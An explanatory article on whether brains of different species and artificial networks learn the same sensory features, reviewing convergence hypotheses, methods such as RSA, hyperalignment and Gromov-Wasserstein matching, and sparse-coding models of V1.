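# Do different brains learn the same sensory features? Neuroscience as a test of convergent representation

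## The claim under test and what would count as evidence

Convergent representation is the idea that different learners facing the same world come to describe it internally in much the same terms. These learners, or *observers*, may be people, other animals or artificial neural networks (computer programs, loosely modelled on brains, that learn from examples). No observer can keep everything its senses deliver, so it needs *abstractions*, which are summaries that drop detail and keep what is useful for prediction. Examples are an edge, a ripe fruit and a familiar face. *Convergence* happens when observers with different histories or designs arrive at the same abstraction.

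The idea matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because a machine that already divided up the world as people do would be easier to instruct and inspect. Neuroscience offers a test because people, monkeys, mice, owls and flies live in overlapping environments but have different eyes, ancestors and wiring, and experimenters can record their brain activity.

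### Five hypotheses

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away in space or time is much smaller than a full description of the system. To predict what a tank of gas will do to the machine around it, an engineer needs the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The second part is that these small summaries are the concepts people use, such as "tree" or "car". The third is that a wide variety of other learners will come to use roughly the same summaries. Brain recordings bear on the second and third parts, but can do little to test the first, which is a matter of physics and mathematics. Someone could also accept the first part and reject the third. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis,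 gives the example of general relativity, which may be the right way to think about gravity even though plenty of intelligent beings will never think of it.

The hypothesis also has a strong and a weaker version. In the strong version, each part of the world has one natural set of abstractions, and every capable observer ends up with it. In the weaker version, there is a small range of useful abstractions, and different observers learn different ones. A lasting difference between two capable observers would count against the strong version. It would be compatible with the weaker version as long as such differences fall into a few distinct kinds rather than a continuum.

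Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial networks, came to a similar claim by looking at individual units. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) called it universality, the claim that analogous features, and the circuits that connect them, form across different networks and tasks. A feature here is a quantity that a network computes from its input, such as how strongly an image patch resembles a curve at a certain angle. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of low-level features keep turning up in image-recognition networks, and they admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. But they said it would be extremely strong evidence if a network revealed a feature that biologists had not known, and biologists then found it in a brain. This is a sensible standard, because features that everybody already expects are easy to find. Their candidate for such a feature was the high-low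 frequency detector, a unit that responds where fine detail on one side of a boundary meets smoothness on the other.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, goals and even kinds of data, such as pictures or text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few; larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one; and deep networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger.

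Their definition of agreement is worth having exactly, since much of the brain research uses a close relative of it. A representation is a function *f* that turns each input *x* into a list of numbers. From it one can compute a table of similarities, with one entry for each pair of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two lists, as vectors, are long and point in the same direction. Two observers agree to the extent that their tables match, even if no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

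Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealized world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each sense turns every event into exactly one observation, with no two events producing the same one. A learner practises telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, its similarities approach, up to a constant,

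log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

which measures how much likelier observation *a* becomes when *b* has occurred nearby. Because the senses are one-to-one, this number is the same whether *a* and *b* are events, pictures or sentences. So a learner that only sees and a learner that only reads end up with the same table.

The premise that observations record events one-to-one fails for real brains, because no eye or ear does this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the senses lose information (touch can convey a shape but not its colour), and they propose a weaker claim for such cases. Two representations will agree only up to a limit set by how much information the signals share and by the capacity of each learner. They discuss brains in one short passage, which notes that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues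 (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, derived predictions from this idea. If brains and models are both converging on the same representation of reality, then whatever makes models more similar to each other, such as size or a broader range of tasks, should also make them more similar to the brain. Applied to animals, the same reasoning implies that species with more capable and more general-purpose brains should have more similar representations than narrow specialists do.

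Two rival hypotheses appeared in 2026. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, uses evolution as its model. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved nearly the same outline from very different ancestors because water resists every fast swimmer in the same way. But the outline also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. On this view, observers share an abstraction when they have similar data, constraints and aims, and they can stop sharing it when any of these changes. The essay gives the example of image classifiers, which label ordinary photographs as people do but can label an apple a toaster after a barely visible change to the pixels. For brains, the corresponding prediction is that two species could match well on natural scenes but differ on images that an experimenter designs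 to distinguish them.

The other rival takes its name from *Umwelt*, a German word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but they do not see red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that an observer's representations depend on its ecological constraints, meaning its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply. Two observers' representations are alike where their constraints overlap. Two people should therefore agree on coarse distinctions, such as faces against other objects, and differ over finer ones, while a fly should share less with either of them. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all register a solid obstacle. But they doubt that a larger brain and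 more experience would close the remaining gaps, and they write that a bee with both would still not have human representations.

For brains, the hypotheses disagree mostly about how to explain differences between species. Bosch and colleagues read the Platonic view as treating every mismatch as noise or failed learning, and hold that real mismatches are systematic and suit the animal's way of life. An experimenter can check whether a mismatch is systematic by measuring each animal twice. If a mouse and a monkey differ no more than the monkey differs from itself on another day, there is no species difference to explain. If the difference recurs and matches how the two animals live, this supports the Umwelt hypothesis, but less than its proponents suggest, because the softer Platonic version, with its ceiling on shared information, also implies stable differences between a bee and a person.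 A better test would compare two species with similar senses, ample capacity and different goals. The Platonic view implies that they should agree closely if both are generalists, while the Umwelt view implies that they should not. The convergent abstraction and Umwelt hypotheses are so similar that brain data will seldom favour one over the other.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that a failure to converge could count against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the two observers shared the same senses, surroundings, constraints (such as memory) and goals. It gives the example of two programs that play a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares and differ only in how they score points. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black centre. The first would probably form the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and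 the second would have no use for them. The essay objects that with all four conditions in place, the hypothesis is close to trivial.

The concessions in a reply in the discussion under the essay are much smaller. According to the reply, observers do need roughly the same environment, but different senses only raise the level of ability at which convergence starts (people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once scientists could detect them). A failure to converge under different constraints or goals would be one of the clearest refutations, provided that the goals require general-purpose abilities and the observers have them. Less capable observers may use only some of the natural abstractions. This makes the evidence from animal research lopsided. Finding that a fly shares an abstraction with people would be real support for the hypothesis, but finding that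 it lacks one would hardly count against the hypothesis, because a fly is a narrow specialist.

### Neurons, features and recordings

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Experimenters usually measure its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the input, and the pattern within it, that changes this rate. A neuron early in the visual system might fire rapidly when a vertical edge appears in one small patch of the scene, and hardly respond when the edge is horizontal or somewhere else. In hearing, a receptive field can be a narrow band of pitches.

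In primates, signals from the eye pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. From there, the pathway for recognizing objects runs forward through several areas, including V4 in the middle and inferior temporal cortex (IT) near the end. Along this pathway, receptive fields grow larger and neurons respond to more complicated patterns. The human counterpart of IT is ventral temporal cortex.

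Features can be sorted roughly by level. Low-level features are edges, pitch and local colour; mid-level features include curves, textures and parts of objects; and high-level features are object categories and, beyond those, meanings and values. The physics of light constrains edges for every animal with eyes, while a category such as "tool" depends far more on what the animal does. Different brains are therefore more likely to share low-level features, and finding that they do is not enough to assume they share higher-level ones.

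Three recording methods supply most of the evidence:

- **Electrodes.** A fine probe beside a cell picks up its individual spikes, to the millisecond. The probe requires surgery, so most such recordings come from animals, and it reaches only a small sample of the cells.
- **Calcium imaging.** Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters give the cells a dye or a protein that glows in response, and watch hundreds or thousands of them at once through a microscope. The glow lags behind the spikes. The method suits mice and flies best.
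- **Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).** A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with nearby neural activity over several seconds. It needs no surgery, so it is the main method for healthy people. Its unit is the *voxel*, a small block of tissue, often two or three millimetres across, that holds many thousands of neurons.

An fMRI match between two people shows that large populations of cells respond similarly, but not whether the individual cells in those populations have the same receptive fields.

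McDougall's 2021 review of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis proposed testing it with neuroimaging, by recording a person's brain activity for a concept and comparing it with the activity of an artificial network. McDougall was cautious about the prospects, noting that brains are far harder to look into than networks and that scientists cannot isolate activity in a human brain down to the single neuron. The second claim is slightly too strong, because electrodes implanted in some epilepsy patients do record single cells, though doctors place the electrodes according to medical need. McDougall's other worry, that the single neuron may be the wrong unit to study, has held up better.

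### Other reasons why two brains might match

If two brains respond similarly to the same set of pictures, they may have learned the same abstraction from the same world. There are at least four other explanations, and most comparisons fail to rule out at least one of them.

The first explanation to consider for shared features is inheritance. Biologists call a likeness that two species owe to a common ancestor *homology*. Sharks and dolphins evolved their similar outlines separately, but they inherited their backbones from a common ancestor. Brains also have many homologous parts, and genes can lay down much of their wiring before an animal has seen anything. Two macaques might therefore have inherited the same edge detectors, just as they inherited thumbs. Inheritance is a weaker explanation when species are more distantly related, but it remains possible. The human and macaque lines parted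 roughly 25 million years ago, those of mammals and birds more than 300 million years ago, and those of vertebrates and insects more than 500 million years ago. Evolution can also arrive at the same solution twice. Bosch and colleagues cite light-sensing systems, which evolved independently several times. That would be convergence, but over generations rather than within one animal's lifetime.

Similar sense organs may also explain why different brains learn the same features. Most people have three types of colour-sensing cell in the eye, while Bosch and colleagues count sixteen types of light receptor in the mantis shrimp. If people everywhere judge orange to lie between red and yellow, the reason may be their retinas rather than anything they learned about the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same point with two learners that are identical except that one has a colour camera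 and the other a black-and-white one, so only the first could form the concept "blue".

Animals may also learn the same features because they face the same tasks, such as finding food, avoiding predators and recognizing their own kind. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) considers this objection for brains and artificial networks, which receive similar images and solve similar problems. It answers that evolution, development and local changes between neurons are a very different route from the optimization of a computer program, so a likeness that emerges from both cannot be an accident of either. This shows that the solution does not depend on one method of learning, but it leaves open whether a different task would lead to the same solution. Networks also differ from people less than their circuitry suggests. Bosch and colleagues point out that people took the photographs and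 named the categories. *An Ontology of Representations* argues on similar grounds that AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, which has already passed through human instruments and theories.

Finally, the match may come from the measurement. A common method fits a formula that predicts one observer's responses from another's, and Bosch and colleagues warn that a formula with many adjustable numbers can hide real differences. The length of the lists matters too. López-Cardona and colleagues report that when Lin and others allowed for the larger number of dimensions in larger language models, those models' advantage in predicting brain activity shrank or even reversed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that chance correlations could account for part of the apparent agreement among networks. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university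 in Lausanne, re-examined that agreement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). One of them, Maria Brbic, recalls in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* that the team kept asking what the similarity scores meant.

Even an accurately measured correlation between two units doesn't show that they detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues imagine one unit that detects fur and another that detects the bodies of dogs. Their responses would be correlated on ordinary photographs, so an experimenter needs unusual pictures to tell them apart, such as a fur coat or a shaved dog. Noisy recordings can cause the opposite error by making identical brains look different.

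### Why a strong test keeps the world fixed

A mismatch between two observers is uninformative if they have lived in different worlds. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and no version of the hypothesis implies otherwise. A test therefore has to keep the world the same, or nearly so, while varying the observers' ancestry, sense organs and tasks, as well as the methods of measurement. If the match persists when one of these factors changes, that factor is ruled out as the explanation. The world itself becomes the most likely source if the match survives changes in all of them.

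No actual pair of animals gives such a clean comparison. An owl and a monkey share only a very distant ancestor, but both have forward-facing, camera-like eyes and need to judge distance. A fly and a mouse differ in nearly everything, so a match would be impressive but a mismatch would be hard to interpret. Two people differ in little besides their experience, so agreement between them is poor evidence that very different observers would agree. Disagreement would be much stronger evidence against the claim, because if people with nearly the same genes, eyes and needs formed different abstractions from the same surroundings, there would be little reason to expect the abstractions of a mouse or a machine to match ours.

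Even a match between distant species cannot show whether each animal learned the feature or was born with it, because the feature may have evolved separately in each lineage. To test this, experimenters can hold the genes fixed and change the sensory input, either by rearing animals of one species in altered surroundings or by redirecting the nerves from one sense organ to a different part of the brain. A feature that changes with the new input must depend at least partly on experience. If the feature still develops on schedule, it probably doesn't depend on experience, or at least not on the part that the experimenters changed.

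## How the responses of two brains are compared

### Why neurons cannot be paired one to one

The most direct way to compare two brains would be to match each neuron in one with its counterpart in the other and check whether they respond to the same things. Researchers can do this in a few small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, each with a name and a typical position, as *Fast deep neural correspondence for tracking and identifying neurons in C. elegans* explains. Snails, arthropods and segmented worms also have neurons that researchers can recognize from one individual to the next, according to *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*.

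Nobody has a list that matches the individual neurons of one mouse, monkey or person to those of another. An electrode recording does not identify the cell it came from, and *Sequencing the Connectome* describes how researchers often treat the cells in an area as interchangeable "units" that differ only in their responses. Whole areas do correspond between brains. For example, everyone's visual cortex contains a map of the visual field. But the arrangement of the individual neurons behind a given function differs from person to person, as Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024) note in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*.

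Even when researchers can identify the same neuron in every animal, it may not do the same thing in each. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* compared such neurons in worms and found that most behaved in consistently different ways in different individuals during at least one type of movement.

Any comparison of larger brains must therefore allow some rearrangement, and methods differ mainly in how much they allow. Let *X* be a table of observer A's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron or voxel, and let *Y* be the same table for observer B. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) counts two tables as the same representation if some transformation from a chosen set turns one into the other. The strictest useful set contains only reorderings of the columns, so every neuron in A must have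 an exact counterpart in B. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) relaxes this just enough to compare populations of different sizes, by letting several neurons share a match. Allowing more transformations makes a match easier to find but less informative.

One small example illustrates all the methods. Two observers have two neurons each, and the numbers are changes from each neuron's baseline firing rate, so a negative number is a drop.

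| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Observer B | (0, −3) | (1, −3) | (4, 0) |

A's first neuron responds to the two animals, while B's first neuron responds mostly to the car. Across the three stimuli, the correlation is about −0.97 between the first neurons and 0.97 between the second neurons. Pairing A's first neuron with B's second, and A's second with B's first, gives correlations of −1 and 1. The average correlation is zero under either pairing, so by this measure A and B have nothing in common.

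### Inter-subject correlation

If the same place in two brains does roughly the same job, the experimenter can skip the pairing problem and compare places. Two people watch the same film in a scanner, and the experimenter correlates the activity of a voxel in one person with that of the corresponding voxel in the other, moment by moment. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, divide the activity of a voxel in person A into three parts:

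x_A(t) = α_A c(t) + β_A id_A(t) + ε_A(t)

Here c(t) is the response to the film that everybody shares, id_A(t) is A's own response to it (perhaps a scene brings back a memory), and ε_A(t) is noise and activity unrelated to the film. The inter-subject correlation is

r_AB = corr( x_A(t), x_B(t) )

The two people share only c(t), so the correlation rises with the weights α_A and α_B. When Nastase and colleagues simulated time courses that were half shared signal and half noise, the correlation was about 0.5. The other person's activity serves as the prediction, so the experimenter does not need to predict what the region should respond to.

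The score does not depend on the overall level or strength of the responses, but it does depend on their location and timing. If the cat, dog and car were successive moments in a film, A's and B's first neurons would score −0.97. A high score therefore shows that activity rises and falls at the same moments in the same place in both brains. It does not identify the feature responsible, which for a voxel in auditory cortex might just be loudness.

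A low score is harder to interpret, because a strong personal response to the film and no response both give a correlation near zero. Showing the film to the same person twice can help tell these apart, although people get used to a film, and some personal reactions will come at different moments the second time.

### Representational similarity analysis

Another approach compares the distances between stimuli instead of matching places in the brain. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region as a space with one axis per neuron, in which each stimulus is a point. The *representational geometry* is the set of distances between these points. Stimuli that evoke nearly the same pattern of activity lie close together, and the region hardly distinguishes them.

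Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, begins by estimating the response pattern for each stimulus. It then computes the distance between every pair of patterns, for instance the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance,

d_ij = ‖x_i − x_j‖

and enters the distances in a table. Finally, it correlates one observer's table with the other's:

RSA score = corr( d^A_ij , d^B_ij ) over all pairs i < j

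Like the similarity tables of Huh and colleagues, this method does not require each neuron in one brain to have a counterpart in the other. In the example, A's distances are 1 between cat and dog, 4.24 between dog and car, and 5 between cat and car. B's distances are the same, so the score is 1, even though no pairing of the neurons worked.

The reason is that B's points are A's points turned through a right angle. A rotation *R* leaves every inner product between patterns unchanged, because

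(XR)(XR)ᵀ = X R Rᵀ Xᵀ = XXᵀ

and the straight-line distances follow from the inner products. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) traces the tolerance of RSA to this step, in which it replaces the raw responses with XXᵀ. Correlating the tables also disregards overall scale, so an observer with the same geometry and twice the firing rates would still score 1. A high score can thus establish that two observers separate the stimuli in the same proportions. It cannot establish that any neuron in one has the same receptive field as a neuron in the other.

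The choice of distance can change the result. According to Pohl, Walker and colleagues in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, the most common choice is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across neurons. It subtracts each pattern's average first, so a rotation can change it. In the example, A's car is at a correlation distance of 2 from both animals, but B's three stimuli are all at a distance of 0 from one another. This is an extreme case, because with two neurons the correlation can only be 1 or −1, but the problem remains in larger populations.

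### Hyperalignment and orthogonal Procrustes

If one observer's responses are a rotated version of another's, an experimenter can look for the rotation itself. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix *R* that minimizes

‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

where the double bars mean the sum of all the squared differences, and the condition restricts *R* to rotations and reflections. It has an exact solution. Factor XᵀY by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and the best *R* is UVᵀ. In the example, the answer is the quarter turn that takes each point (x, y) to (y, −x). Applied to A's responses, it reproduces B's with no error at all, whereas the best reordering of the neurons leaves a squared difference of 70.

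Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, built this into a method for groups, called *hyperalignment*. Coarse distinctions, such as animate against inanimate, occupy similar places in most people's ventral temporal cortex, but the finer patterns had no known arrangement in common. Volunteers watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner, so that any two people's responses could be matched moment by moment. The researchers rotated the second person's responses onto the first's, the third person's onto the average of those two, and so on through the group. They then aligned everyone to the resulting average, and finally to the updated average.

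Hyperalignment disregards the same differences as RSA with straight-line distances, because rotation preserves those distances. It can also predict new responses. An experimenter can compute the rotation from responses to one half of a film and test whether it lines up the responses to the other half. This test is essential because the method always returns the best available rotation, whether or not the two brains are alike, and a rotation in a space of 500 voxels has 124,750 adjustable numbers. The variety of the stimuli also matters. Haxby and colleagues found that rotations computed from a few categories of still pictures worked for those pictures but not for the film.

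### Linear regression

Regression drops the restriction to rotations. It looks for any table of weights *W* that predicts B's responses from A's, by minimizing

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Many experimenters add the second term, which penalizes large weights so that the formula does not fit the noise. *W* can rotate, stretch or squash the space, and it can flatten some of its dimensions altogether.

Suppose a third observer, C, responds to the cat with (3, 0) and to both the dog and the car with (4, 0), so it cannot tell a dog from a car. Regression still predicts C's responses perfectly from A's, because A's two neurons sum to 3 for the cat and 4 for the other two. It fails in the opposite direction because C responds identically to the dog and the car, while A responds differently to each.

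A good prediction from A to C therefore shows that A's responses contain the stimulus information in C's, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This is a much weaker kind of similarity than a shared geometry. Predicting A from C as well helps, as does testing on stimuli that were not used to fit the weights.

### Matching without labels

Everything so far, apart from the distance tables themselves, needs us to know which of A's responses belongs with which of B's. In *unsupervised alignment*, the experimenter instead shuffles B's stimuli, removes their labels, and tries to recover the pairing from the distances within each brain.

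In the example, the correct pairing is easy to find because the three distances are all different. The car is in the two longest distances, the cat is in the shortest and the longest, and the dog is the remaining stimulus. If all three distances had been equal, every pairing would have fitted equally well.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching is a general version of this. Let T_ik be the share of A's stimulus *i* that the method assigns to B's stimulus *k*, with each stimulus having the same total to give or receive. The method chooses *T* to minimize

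Σ ( d^A_ij − d^B_kl )² T_ik T_jl

over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The sum is small when stimuli that lie close together in A go to stimuli that lie close together in B. The entropic version also favours spreading the assignments out, which makes the search easier.

Three stimuli have only six possible pairings, few enough to check by hand. The correct pairing gives a total squared mismatch of 0 across the three distances. Swapping cat and dog gives 1.15, and any pairing that misplaces the car gives at least 21. A little noise could therefore confuse the cat with the dog, but confusing either with the car would take much more. In larger sets too, broad groups will be easier to recover than their individual members.

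Twenty stimuli can be paired in more than two quintillion ways, so a computer cannot try them all, and search methods can stop at a wrong answer. Nakamura and colleagues, who maximize a closely related measure of agreement between the two tables, start from many random orders and keep the best result. They then compute a Procrustes rotation from the pairs. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) group each person's responses into clusters and match the clusters by the distances between them. They use the matches to find a first rotation, then refine it. They could do this with people who had seen entirely different pictures, and used shared pictures only to check the result.

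Success at this is better evidence than a high RSA score alone, because it requires a geometry distinctive enough to identify the stimuli. It doesn't explain the rotation, so it reveals no more about single neurons than RSA does. Failure is weak evidence, because noise or a symmetrical set of stimuli could cause it. The processing may also create some of the similarity. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues first condensed each person's responses with a separately trained network of the same design, and they acknowledge that they have not yet determined how much the shared design contributed.

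### Noise, voxels and coarse categories

Noise in the recordings keeps even identical brains from a perfect score, and the *noise ceiling* is the highest score that it allows. For a correlation between two observers, a standard approximation is

r_observed ≈ r_true × √( reliability_A × reliability_B )

where reliability is how well an observer's measurements correlate with a repeat of themselves. If both reliabilities are 0.5, two observers with identical geometries will score about 0.5, and an observed score of 0.45 would mean almost complete agreement.

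Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, estimate the ceiling for a group. The upper bound is the average correlation between each person's distance table and the mean table of the whole group. It overestimates the ceiling because the mean includes each person's own noise. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's table and the mean table of the others. A model that falls short of the ceiling has something wrong with it, but if the ceiling is low and the model reaches it, the experiment needs better data.

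This kind of ceiling has a serious drawback for studying convergence, because it treats every difference between people as noise. If half of the group really organized animals differently from the other half, the ceiling would fall, and a model based on the average could still reach it. Here too, researchers can separate lasting differences from noise by recording each person repeatedly.

fMRI adds another problem because each voxel pools thousands of neurons. Suppose a voxel averages the two neurons in the example. Observer A's voxel then gives 1.5 for the cat and 2 for both the dog and the car, while B's gives −1.5, −1 and 2. The two geometries were identical before averaging, but now the dog looks the same as the car in A and is much closer to the cat in B. Averaging can also hide a real difference. An observer whose neurons both responded with 2 to dogs and to cars would have the same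 voxel responses as A to these two stimuli, even though only A's neurons distinguish them.

Patterns across many voxels recover some of the lost detail. But averaging best preserves the signals that neighbouring neurons share, so it favours broad distinctions that occupy large patches of cortex. A match between two people's voxels is therefore better evidence for shared coarse categories than for shared fine features.

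Broad distinctions can also produce a high RSA score by themselves. If the cat and the dog are swapped in B's distance table, it still correlates with A's at 0.94, because the large distances between the animals and the car dominate both tables. In a larger example, two observers view ten pictures of animals and ten of objects. For both observers, the average distance between an animal and an object is 4 units greater than the average distance within either group. All other variation in the two tables is unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1. The tables will correlate at about 0.8, although the observers agree only on which pictures show animals. Correlating the distances within each group separately would reveal this, because those correlations would be near zero.

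The choice of correlation measure can also lead researchers to the wrong model. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known geometry and tested which of several models fitted best. With Spearman's rank correlation, which is very common, two crude category models scored higher than the true geometry. These models predict many equal distances, and Spearman's correlation penalises such ties too little. The true geometry scored highest with Kendall's τ_A, which measures the proportion of pairs of distances that both tables put in the same order.

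A comparison by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues shows that two measures can rank methods in opposite orders on real recordings. When they mapped people's brain responses to photographs into the feature space of a language model, the RSA score between people was 0.76, but a person's response identified the matching response in someone else, out of 515, only 35% of the time. Their own method had a lower RSA score, 0.63, but identified the matching response 78% of the time. A language model's features may emphasize a picture's general subject over its details, which would raise the RSA score and lower the identification rate.

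### When a response counts as a representation

Two brains can respond alike without either representing the feature the experimenter has in mind. Pohl and colleagues set out four properties that neuroscientists look for before saying that a response *r* represents a feature *s*. Their running example is a brain response that might represent the ripeness of an apple.

Two of the properties depend on the mutual information I(s; r), which is the amount by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the feature. *H* stands for the total uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity:

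sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

A response is highly sensitive to an apple's ripeness if an experimenter can work out from it how ripe the apple is, and highly specific if it changes with ripeness and little else. Sensitivity is easy to achieve. For example, a complex enough formula can extract an object's category from activity in early visual areas, because the information has to pass through them to reach the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Responses in IT are much more specific to the category than those in early visual areas.

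Invariance concerns some other feature *n*, such as colour:

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

The vertical bar means "once *s* is known". Invariance is 1 if the response does not depend on colour among equally ripe apples. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, just as a fur detector can look like a dog detector. Testing apples that stay green when ripe would reveal the mistake. Comparisons between species have the same weakness, because two animals might both seem to represent ripeness when one is responding to colour and the other to smell.

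The last property is functionality, which means that the rest of the brain uses the information. A correlation with behaviour is only weak evidence of this, because activity can spill over into an area that plays no part in the decision. Establishing functionality therefore requires an intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which Salzman and others stimulated neurons in an area of the monkey brain called MT that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys' reports of motion shifted towards that direction. Damaging MT with chemicals impairs monkeys' perception of motion, and disrupting the corresponding human area with magnetic pulses has the same effect in people. Similarly, interfering with parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, disrupts judgements of how many things there are in both species.

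## Early visual features across species, in theory and in recordings

Early vision differs from most claimed cases of shared abstraction because a theory predicts what the shared features should look like. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that sensory neurons should describe the outside world accurately with as few of them active as possible. This is one form of the *efficient coding* hypothesis. If Barlow was right, someone who had studied only photographs could work out what the first cells in the visual cortex respond to. The argument is not specific to any species, so the answer should hold for any animal that sees similar scenes.

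### What natural images have in common

Natural scenes make up a tiny share of all possible images. A grid of random grey values almost always looks like static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and how closely two pixels vary together depends only on the distance between them, as *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) notes. Most of the variance comes from gradual changes from light to dark rather than fine detail.

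Principal components analysis learns only from these correlations between pairs of pixels. It finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance in a set of image patches, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) applied it to patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The 64 resulting patterns were waves that spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the visual cortex.

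Principal component analysis fails because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't reveal edges. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. At a sharp edge, waves of many widths change from dark to light at the same point. The correlations depend on how strong each wave is, but not on whether the waves line up. Olshausen and Field checked this with noise that had the same wave strengths as natural images but randomly shifted waves, and therefore no edges. The principal components of the noise looked identical to those of natural images.

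A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), describes attempts to rebuild a picture of squiggly lines from its statistics. The statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels were not enough to reproduce the lines, but the statistics of whole blocks of 3 × 3 pixels were.

### From sparse activity to edge filters

Olshausen and Field's own model describes a patch of image *I* as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

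I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns stay the same for every patch. The weights aᵢ, which stand for the activity of model neurons, change from one patch to the next. The program chooses both to minimize

E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ / σᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all the pixels. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for activity, in which σᵢ is the typical activity of unit *i* and λ sets how much the charge matters. One version of *S* is log(1 + a²), which makes it cheaper to concentrate activity in a few units than to spread it around. With σ set to 1, two units that each respond with 2 cost 3.2 between them. One unit that responds with 2.83 has the same total squared activity and costs only 2.2.

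Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the program holds the patterns fixed and finds the best activities for the current patch. Each activity changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ / σᵢ) S′(aᵢ / σᵢ)

Here bᵢ measures how well the pattern matches the patch. Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between two patterns, so units with similar patterns suppress each other, and usually only the best match stays active. The last term pushes weak activity towards zero. In the second step, the program adjusts each pattern by a small amount proportional to

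⟨ aᵢ × (I − Î) ⟩

which is the unit's activity times whatever the reconstruction Î missed, averaged over many patches. An active unit's pattern thus grows to cover the part of the image that the model had failed to reproduce.

Representing an image with few active units should favor patterns that are *localized* and *oriented*. Suppose a row of eight pixels is dark on the left half and light on the right. Reproducing it takes four cosine waves that run the length of the row, in addition to the average brightness, but one step-shaped pattern could replace all four. Most edges in a scene occupy only a small region, so localized patterns can represent them with the fewest active units. A contour also continues in one direction, so one unit with an oriented pattern stretched along it can replace several units with round patterns.

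Third, the patterns are *band-pass*, meaning each responds only to a limited range of spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles in a given stretch of the image). Because natural contours bend and are rough at every scale, the waves at any one place line up over only part of the range from coarse to fine. A filter that covers one to two octaves (doublings of frequency) captures this alignment best.

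In their main experiment, Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. They first evened out the strength of coarse and fine detail in the photographs so that coarse detail would not dominate the error. After about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the patterns were localized, oriented and band-pass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, the V1 neurons that the model was meant to explain. The patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

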